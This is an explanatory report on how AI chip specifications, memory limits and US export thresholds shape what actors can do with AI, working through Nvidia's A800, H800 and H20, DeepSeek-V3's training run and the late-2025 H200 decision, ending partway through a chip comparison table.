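# How decisions about AI chips shape what states and other actors can do with AI

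## AI chips, their performance figures and the people who decide what gets built

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training means building a model from data by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both require large amounts of calculation, called compute, and most of it happens in data centres that hold thousands of chips. A few companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture the best ones, and the US government has restricted who may buy them since October 2022. These companies and governments decide how fast a chip runs, how much memory it comes with, when it is released and who can buy it. Their decisions determine much of what an army, a ministry, a company or a hobbyist can do with AI.

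### What the chip does, and four figures that describe it

The most common AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw video game graphics. Drawing a scene and running a neural network both require many small, identical calculations that can run at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of AI work is multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, and that a GPU's many parallel units handle this far better than a computer's central processor. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units dedicated to matrix multiplication. Each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Huawei's Ascend do the same kind of work.

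The numbers in those grids can vary in length. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but halving the length usually doubles the chip's speed. Every AI chip therefore has several speeds, and a quoted speed means little without the bit length.

Speed, in operations per second, is the figure sellers advertise. Memory size, in gigabytes (GB), determines whether a model fits on the chip. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move from that memory to the arithmetic units, and interconnect speed is the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips working on the same model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, uses the same four figures in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter who wants BIS to consider a sale to China case by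 case must state all four, plus peak power consumption, and have an independent American laboratory confirm the chip's capabilities.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. The gap matters because memory limits performance in much of what people now do with AI.

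### Who decides, and how early

Nvidia's designers have the most influence over which AI chips get built. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate that GPUs account for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators, and they cite a projection that Nvidia alone will hold 70 to 75% of the market through the decade. Nvidia's design decisions can also disadvantage some users. Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers, but AI almost never does, so Nvidia gave 64-bit arithmetic less room on its chips as its customers moved to AI. Its 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that by 2025 AMD's best GPU was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in that format.

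Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. It mainly uses TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry's equipment can pattern only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's chips had grown close to that limit by the time its 2024 Blackwell generation began joining separate pieces of silicon into one processor. Foundry capacity is also scarce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to China to certify that their orders will not take capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.

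Memory makers have also become a constraint, because a designer may want more memory on a chip and be unable to buy it. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, whereas the price of ordinary memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025 (before a general surge in 2026). Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency as expecting the HBM shortage that began in 2025 to last at least until the end of 2027.

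Buyers also help decide what gets built. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta own most of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A large enough buyer can design its own chips. Google announced its first TPU in 2016, and *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that system-level performance grew 3,600-fold over five generations of its training machines. Governments write the export rules and are increasingly involved in buying chips too. State-supported projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although companies own most of the resulting hardware.

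All of these people have to decide long before anyone uses the chip. Jeff Dean of Google, in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), put the time from the start of a project to installation in a data centre at 18 to 24 months. The chip must then stay in service for at least three years to pay for itself, so its designers have to guess what AI will look like two to five years ahead. Companies covered by *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (2022) reported longer development times, including research and programming software, of three or four years for a first accelerator and at least two or three for a successor. The sums at risk have since grown, and a single generation now commits billions of dollars years before deployment, according to *Coco* (2026), a paper on a design assistant for TPU architects. After delivery, chips typically take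 weeks or months to enter operation.

The delay may be shrinking. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to get their inference chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* compares this with the usual several years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that Nvidia uses AI to adapt its library of standard circuit elements overnight, a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. But it also quotes the company's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that AI is still a long way from designing a chip alone. After tape-out, Jalapeño still had to go through validation and early testing before it could go into servers, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*,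 with large-scale installation due to start only at the end of 2026.

An agency can change an export threshold overnight, but designing a new chip to fit it takes many months or longer. Companies can respond faster by altering an existing chip, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800 for China.

### From specifications to a training run

The compute that goes into a training run is a product of four things:

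training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Take 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the 16-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, and run them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large run. The product is

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

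Patel and Singh list 3.1 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so the run in this example is a hundred times as large. Public estimates for GPT-4 are around 10^25 operations, though OpenAI has never confirmed them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 took about 6.3 × 10^24, which this cluster would complete in 18 days.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, an increase in one can make up for a decrease in another. A buyer who can get only chips of half the speed can use 20,000 of them, or wait 180 days. The buyer loses money, electricity and time. In practice, doubling the number of chips does not quite make up for halving their speed, because chips in larger clusters are harder to keep busy and spend more of their time exchanging data. If utilisation on the 20,000 slower chips drops from 40% to 30%, the run takes 120 days instead of 90. Interconnect speed,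 which is not a separate factor in the formula, affects the result through utilisation.

### From specifications to answers

Inference works differently. A language model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is called decoding. Prefill resembles training and needs arithmetic. Decoding needs memory bandwidth, because for every new token the chip has to read the model's weights out of memory again. That puts a ceiling on the speed one user can get:

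tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 GB. On a chip with 4 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, about the maximum for five stacks of 2022-standard HBM, the ceiling is 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

Engineers can use the roofline model to work out how little of a chip's arithmetic capacity decoding uses. In this model, a task's attainable speed is either the chip's peak speed or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs on each byte it reads, whichever is smaller. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a bandwidth of 4 TB/s needs 250 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decoding for one user performs only two, a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte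 weight, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its advertised speed.

The remedy is batching. If many users' requests run together, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to all. Each user does bring some extra data to read, the key-value cache, in which the model keeps its working record of the conversation so far. With weights of size W, a cache of size K per user, bandwidth B and n users, the total becomes

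total tokens per second ≤ n × B ÷ (W + n × K).

For Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version, Patel and Singh give a cache of 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. Put into the formula, with the same chip and the weights still at 70 GB, it yields these ceilings:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 71 GB |
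| 8 | 50 | 398 | 80 GB |
| 32 | 36 | 1,147 | 112 GB |
| 128 | 17 | 2,166 | 236 GB |

Serving 128 people at once yields nearly forty times the output of serving one. But memory size matters as much as bandwidth, as the last column shows. The original H100 has 80 GB, enough for about eight of these users. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the cache for a single user grows to 42.9 GB, which lowers that user's maximum speed to about 35 tokens per second and raises the memory needed to 113 GB.

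Model designers can also change this calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network, called experts, process each token, but all of them have to be in memory. Mixtral, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 93 GB of memory, but the same chip has to read only about 26 GB per token, so it can generate at most about 155 tokens per second for one user.

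A model too large for one chip has to run on several, so its performance also depends on the links between them. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the physical limits on decoding, treats the delay while chips synchronise as a bottleneck alongside bandwidth, memory size and arithmetic. Ma and Patterson add that chips exchange small, frequent messages during decoding, so how quickly each message arrives matters more than how much data the link can carry. Training clusters have mostly been built to prioritise the amount of data the links can carry.

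Reducing a chip's arithmetic speed without changing its memory slows training in proportion and delays the start of answers to long prompts, but barely affects how fast one user's answer then appears. Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, around this difference.

### TPP, performance density and H100-equivalents

Regulators and analysts need to compare unlike chips, and they do it with single numbers. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines as

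TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. In everyday terms, TPP is the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so has one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. Multiplying by bit length cancels out the gain a chip gets from using shorter numbers.

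The cancellation is not always complete, and in that case the highest value counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues give Nvidia's B300 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. These speeds yield values of 36,000 and 56,000, so the chip's TPP is 56,000. Many data sheets advertise speeds that depend on sparsity, which means skipping zeros in the data, but those speeds do not count.

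Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced manufacturing processes. A limit on density prevents designers from avoiding a TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 20. If a designer cut it into quarters and sold four times as many, each would have a TPP of only 4,000, but its density would still be 20.

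H100-equivalents are also used to add up stocks of different chips. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, again without sparsity, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

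All three measures are based on peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory. If two chips have equal TPP but one has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and the other has 2 TB/s, they count as the same number of H100-equivalents, yet the second writes an answer at half the speed. The measures also leave out interconnect and reliability, although a job spread over thousands of chips may have to stop or move when one fails. Software is perhaps the largest omission. AMD's best GPU of 2025 beat Nvidia's by 12% in 16-bit speed and had similar memory, but Del Sozzo and colleagues still expect no major shift in the market. They credit much of Nvidia's position to CUDA, its programming system, which is more efficient than AMD's equivalent and more widely supported. A buyer who switches to a rival chip with the same TPP may get noticeably less work out of it, at least at first.

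Another weakness of H100-equivalents as a measure of national or corporate strength is that they count chips by owner, regardless of who uses them or whether they are installed. A cloud company's chips may be training a customer's model, and delivered chips may still be in crates. The count is useful as a rough guide to how large a training run an owner could mount. It can mislead badly about inference, so it should be reported with bandwidth and memory size.

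### Who gets a capability, and when

Chips improve every year, and the price of a given amount of compute falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that this only partly evens out what different actors can do with AI, and they set out a small model to show why.

An actor invests i dollars in training. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns the dollars into a budget of operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the operations into the performance of the finished model, p = f_a(b). Putting the two together gives

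p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions rise over time. Any fixed level of performance therefore gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Any fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. Both effects come from the same improvement, which benefits the largest investors too. Those investors reach each new capability first and have moved beyond it by the time others catch up.

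According to the paper, the price performance of machine-learning GPUs doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends halve the cost of a capability roughly every six and a half months. If a capability first requires a $100 million training run, an actor with $1 million could reproduce it after about three and a half years, and one with $10,000 after about seven. The actor with $100 million could still buy a hundred times as much compute as the one with $1 million. These timings are only illustrative, since the algorithmic trend comes from image recognition and language models may follow a different one.

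The argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that improvements reach all actors equally, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop each assumption in turn. Spending has risen, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023. Because the increases have come mainly from the largest investors, the leaders' advantage grows. Improvements also reach some actors sooner than others. Leading developers have stopped publishing many of their methods, and companies that design their own chips get them earlier and more cheaply. Export controls also make access unequal, although the paper does not model them. A country cut off from new chips is left with older ones and a worse f_h, and has to make up the difference with money or better algorithms.

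The weakest assumption is that actors use only their own models. Anyone can rent access to a leading model over the internet, and if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Spies can also steal weights. In all these cases, the cost of training no longer protects the leader's advantage. Whether an actor can use published or stolen weights then depends on having enough memory and bandwidth for inference.

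Further gains in performance may also stop mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has barely improved them since, so latecomers have caught up. Steeply diminishing returns or a shortage of training data would have a similar effect. But in contests such as algorithmic trading, a small advantage can be enough to win most of the profits. The value of a lead in chips probably depends more on whether a given military or commercial use of AI is closer to reading digits or to trading than on anything in the formulas.

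Some dangerous capabilities may need little compute from the start. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. They suggest that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon, and the cluster in the training example above could supply that much compute in under a minute. For general-purpose models, they still expect the largest investors to encounter new dangerous capabilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare before those capabilities spread. Leading developers could use that time to build defences with their better models, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, though in biology attackers may keep the advantage even if defenders have better models. If performance levels off and everyone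 has an equally good model, actors with more chips can still run more copies of it, and run them faster.

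## Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20: chips redesigned to fit US limits

In October 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Over the next year and a half, Nvidia brought out three data-centre chips that Chinese customers could buy. The A800 and H800 matched the arithmetic speed of the chips they replaced but had slower links to other chips. After the government changed its limits, Nvidia brought out the H20, which had full-speed links and plenty of fast memory but about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

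### The October 2022 limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its links to other chips, excluding memory, had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in both directions combined. Its speed multiplied by bit length, a figure BIS later named TPP, had to be at least 4,800. Most applications to sell a covered chip to China faced a presumption of denial. BIS wanted to slow China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

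Both limits sat almost exactly on the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2020. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its links carry 600 GB/s:

312 × 16 = 4,992.

That is 4% over the processing limit. Its successor, the H100, was far over. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives it 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 15,832. (Nvidia's own data sheet prints 3,958 trillion, a figure that relies on sparsity and so does not count.)

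A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either figure. It lowered the link speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s on the A800 and from 900 to 400 GB/s on the H800. The H800's TPP stayed at more than three times the limit. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so Nvidia could not rely on a software setting to limit the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as otherwise basically identical to the originals, except that the H800 also lost 64-bit performance, which AI work hardly uses. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip sales until BIS banned them in October 2023.

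### DeepSeek-V3: what 2,048 H800s could do

The best-documented use of the H800 became public in December 2024, more than a year after the ban, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight language model. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, and the model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. This included 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text.

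These figures are enough to work out how much compute the run used and how well the chips performed. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, put the training cost at about 250 billion operations per token. Pre-training therefore took

250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations,

about 60% of what Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 required. Dividing by the 9.6 × 10^9 seconds in 2.664 million chip-hours gives 386 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak 16-bit speed is about 989 trillion, so utilisation was 39%. Zhao and colleagues measured 38.9% on the cluster itself (or 43.7% with a looser way of counting operations).

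That is close to the 40% utilisation a developer might expect from a large cluster of unrestricted chips. But the comparison makes the H800 look slightly better than it was, because DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication at 8 bits, for which the chip is twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 20%.

To get that result, DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's reduced bandwidth. The eight H800s in a server are connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips, and the servers are connected by a slower network called InfiniBand. Nvidia had cut NVLink to 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. Each chip also had its own network card, which carried 50 GB/s between servers. Large models are often trained with tensor parallelism, which splits every matrix across several chips that then have to exchange results constantly.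 Zhao and colleagues found this inefficient over the reduced NVLink and avoided it in training. Instead, they gave each group of chips a different set of the model's layers, spread the experts over eight servers, and saved enough memory elsewhere to make this fit.

Because the experts were spread across chips, every token had to travel to the experts that would process it, and the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds small batches through the layers from both ends, so that one batch's data travels while the chips calculate on another. The method requires keeping two copies of the parameters.

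The engineers also changed the model. V3 sends each token to eight of its 256 specialised experts, and if those were in eight different servers, the same data would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers and sent the data to each server only once, using NVLink to pass it on to the right chips. This at least halved the worst-case network traffic, but moving data still took up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores.

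A second constraint was the number of chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the installed cluster to just over two thousand. At the same utilisation, a cluster of the full size would have completed V3's pre-training in about a week, or trained a model with eight times the compute in the same 54 days. The export limits may have held DeepSeek back more by restricting how many chips it could get than by leading Nvidia to reduce what each chip could do.

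### What the $5.6 million left out

V3 became famous for its reported training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

Some of those experiments were large. To check that 8-bit training was accurate enough, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens. The larger was similar to its previous model, V2, which needs 155 billion operations per token, so each test of that size took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of V3's pre-training. Two dozen experiments on that scale would have doubled the bill. The total also omits salaries and the training of an R1-series reasoning model that DeepSeek used to improve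 V3's reasoning.

Renting chips for a training run also costs a different amount from buying them. If each H800 had cost $30,000, DeepSeek would have spent about $61 million on the chips alone. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of what one successful run would cost someone who already knew how to do it and could rent the hardware, but not of what DeepSeek spent in total to develop the model.

### The October 2023 thresholds and the H20

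By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that the interconnect test did not work. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS dropped the test and relied on TPP and performance density (TPP divided by chip area) instead.

The rule has two tiers for data-centre chips:

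| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Exporter must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Exporter must notify BIS first |

After a notification, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to decide whether the exporter can go ahead without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are exempt below a TPP of 4,800.

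The change restricted both of Nvidia's existing chips for China, and slowing their links further would not have exempted them. The A800's TPP of 4,992 was over the main limit, and with an area of 826 square millimetres its density was 6.04, just above the threshold of 5.92. The H800 exceeded every threshold several times over.

Nvidia's answer was the H20, a version of the H100 with much of its arithmetic disabled. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16. Both give the same TPP:

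296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or 1.3%, below 2,400, the lowest threshold that would have applied to a chip of this size. Another four trillion 8-bit operations per second would have brought it into the notification tier. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's performance density as 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100. The density limit for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is 3.2, so the H20 was about 9% below it.

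| Chip | Links, GB/s | TPP | Performance density | Outside the 2022 limits? | Outside the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | No |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | No | No |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

The density limit gave Nvidia a reason to make the H20 large. With a TPP of 2,368, the chip had to cover more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) to stay under the limit. A smaller chip with the same speed would have been cheaper to make, but it would have required a notification. So Nvidia used silicon the size of an H100 and left much of it idle. Wccftech reports that the H20 has 78 active cores, 41% fewer than the H100. Since the whole chip is 85% slower, each active core must do matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of the rate of an H100 core.

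On 9 November 2023, about two weeks after the rule was officially published, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of the H20. Epoch AI dates the chip's first sales to February 2024.

### Why the H20 was good at inference

None of the new thresholds measured memory, which usually limits how fast a model can write its answer. The H20 has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory that delivers 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s), compared with 80 GB and about 3.35 TB/s for the H100. The formulas from the previous section, applied again to a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,000-token conversations, give these limits for a single chip:

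| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, one user | 47 | 56 |
| Users whose conversations fit in memory | 8 | 20 |
| Tokens per second in total, memory full | 333 | 833 |
| Seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 | 4.7 |

The H20 generates text faster than the H100 and can serve more users, but it takes almost seven times as long to process a long prompt. Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would be over 20% faster than the H100 at language-model inference, close to its 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

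Large operators spread a model over many chips, which shrinks the H20's advantage. The larger total memory lets them serve hundreds of users together, and the H100's extra computing power becomes useful. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek runs V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s, with separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers. Each H800 in the writing group produces about 1,850 tokens per second. At two operations for each of the 37 billion active parameters, that requires about 137 trillion operations per second, which is 7% of the H800's 8-bit peak and less than half of the H20's. Each H800 in the reading group processes 4,026 new tokens per second, which requires 298 trillion operations per second, slightly more than the H20's theoretical peak.

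This estimate leaves out the attention calculation, which compares each token with earlier ones and grows as conversations get longer. It still suggests that a company with both chips could sensibly use H800s to process prompts and H20s to generate answers.

Reasoning models made the H20 more valuable than BIS could easily have foreseen in 2023. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In the example above, the H20 takes about three minutes to write a 10,000-token chain for a single user, and the H100 takes about three and a half. Longer chains increase the share of a company's compute that goes to writing tokens.

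Reasoning models also made the distinction between inference and training less clear. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck. A chip that generates text quickly can therefore help with this stage of training, even if it is poorly suited to pre-training.

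The H20 was weak for pre-training. At the same utilisation, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year to do what DeepSeek's H800s did in 54 days. The links between H20s are fast relative to the chips' computing power, so they might reach a higher utilisation, but even at 60% the job would have taken nearly eight months.

### The licence requirement and its reversal

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Measured by arithmetic speed, those chips equaled 224,000 H100s and made up nearly half of all the compute China had bought legally from foreign suppliers. They had the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.8 million H100s.

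On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered either kind of bandwidth. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also applied to AMD's MI308, a similar chip for the Chinese market.

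The US government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US rules already restricted exports for that purpose, and defined a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The H20 does 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in that space would reach the 32-bit threshold. The Reuters report *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, carried by Fidelity, quoted a group that accused Tencent, a Chinese internet company, of "very likely" breaking this rule with H20s in a training facility.

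The same group said that DeepSeek's cluster for V3 was also likely in breach, but that is harder to establish. If the H800 matches the H100's ordinary 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second, the cluster's 2,048 chips reach only 137 petaflops, which is below the limit. The cluster would exceed the limit if regulators counted TF32, a faster format that Nvidia's Tensor Cores use in place of full 32-bit numbers, or if DeepSeek had more chips in the same place.

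Nvidia first expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. It eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (Nvidia, 2025). The next quarter, sales to customers with a billing address in China fell to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025).

In July 2025 President Trump let H20 sales resume under licence. By then the Chinese government was also impeding sales. Its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the chip, and Chinese companies had been told to stop ordering it, according to Tom's Hardware. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote that the US had approved the H20 in only limited quantities. In December 2025 the US government agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip, which left little reason to buy the H20. In mid-2026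 Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

### Did the thresholds do more than steer the design?

Nvidia's record partly supports critics who argue that numerical limits only give chip designers a specification to work to. The company had a replacement on sale within months of each rule, placed the H20 1.3% below the threshold, and preserved whatever the rules did not limit. But Chinese buyers still received measurably worse chips than the ones they would have chosen.

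The H800's slower links reduced performance only slightly for DeepSeek. The company reached normal utilisation, and the clearest sign of lost performance is that 20 of the chip's 132 cores were used to move data. If faster links had freed all 20 for arithmetic, the chip would have gained at most 18%, and an H100 would have needed some of those cores for communication anyway. The greater burden was the engineering time needed to work around the slow links. DeepSeek had the resources to do this work and published its methods, so other companies could adopt them without repeating it. A less capable team would probably have lost more performance, but the 2022 rule did not seriously hold back the developers it was mainly aimed at.

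Nvidia cut the H20's performance much more than the H800's. To match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s in pre-training, a buyer would need about 13,700 H20s. At 400 watts each, compared with 700 for the H800, they would draw nearly four times the power, and the buyer would also need more servers, network equipment and space. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's 2025 flagship, the B300, offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20.

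A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as other chips improve. When the H20 appeared, the H100 was 6.7 times as fast. By 2025 the gap between the best Nvidia chip and the best one exportable under the 2023 thresholds had reached 23.6 times in TPP, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, although BIS had not lowered the limit. (Part of that increase comes from the B300's 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the gap is about 15 times.)

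Buyers could make up for some of this by spending more, because the thresholds limited each chip but not the number a customer could buy. A company with 100,000 H20s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days could carry out a training run of about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, twelve times the size of V3's. It would pay far more than an American competitor for the same training run.

The 2023 thresholds did little to reduce the inference performance Chinese companies could get from each chip, and for some uses an H20 served them better than an H100. So the critics are right about the 2022 rule and about inference, but wrong about pre-training after 2023. In each case, the rule's effect depended on whether BIS had limited the chip specification that mattered for the work.

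The April 2025 requirement was harder to design around. It specified the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth but gave no formula for the "combination" of the two that would also need a licence, so Nvidia had no exact number to stay below. As a result, neither Nvidia nor its customers could know in advance which chips the government would allow, and Nvidia was left with billions of dollars' worth of H20s that it had built to fit the published limits.

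## The H200 and the B30A: selling China an older chip or a smaller new one

By late 2025 few Chinese buyers wanted Nvidia's H20, and the US government had to decide whether to let the company sell China something better. Nvidia hoped to offer the B30A, a planned chip with about half the computing power of its flagship, the B300. The government could also allow the H200, a full-strength chip from the previous generation that many American companies still used, or keep the H20 as the limit. President Trump ruled out the B30A in November and allowed the H200 on 8 December. Over the next six months the US licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. By November 2026, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips, it had probably sold fewer than 140,000 of them.

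### Three chips compared

The B30A never went on sale, so any comparison relies on its reported specifications. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), the chip would have delivered half the B300's performance at half the price. The last column of this table shows the B300's figures halved.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 296 | 1,979 | 2,250 |
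| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 28,000 |
| Memory, GB | 96 | 141 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
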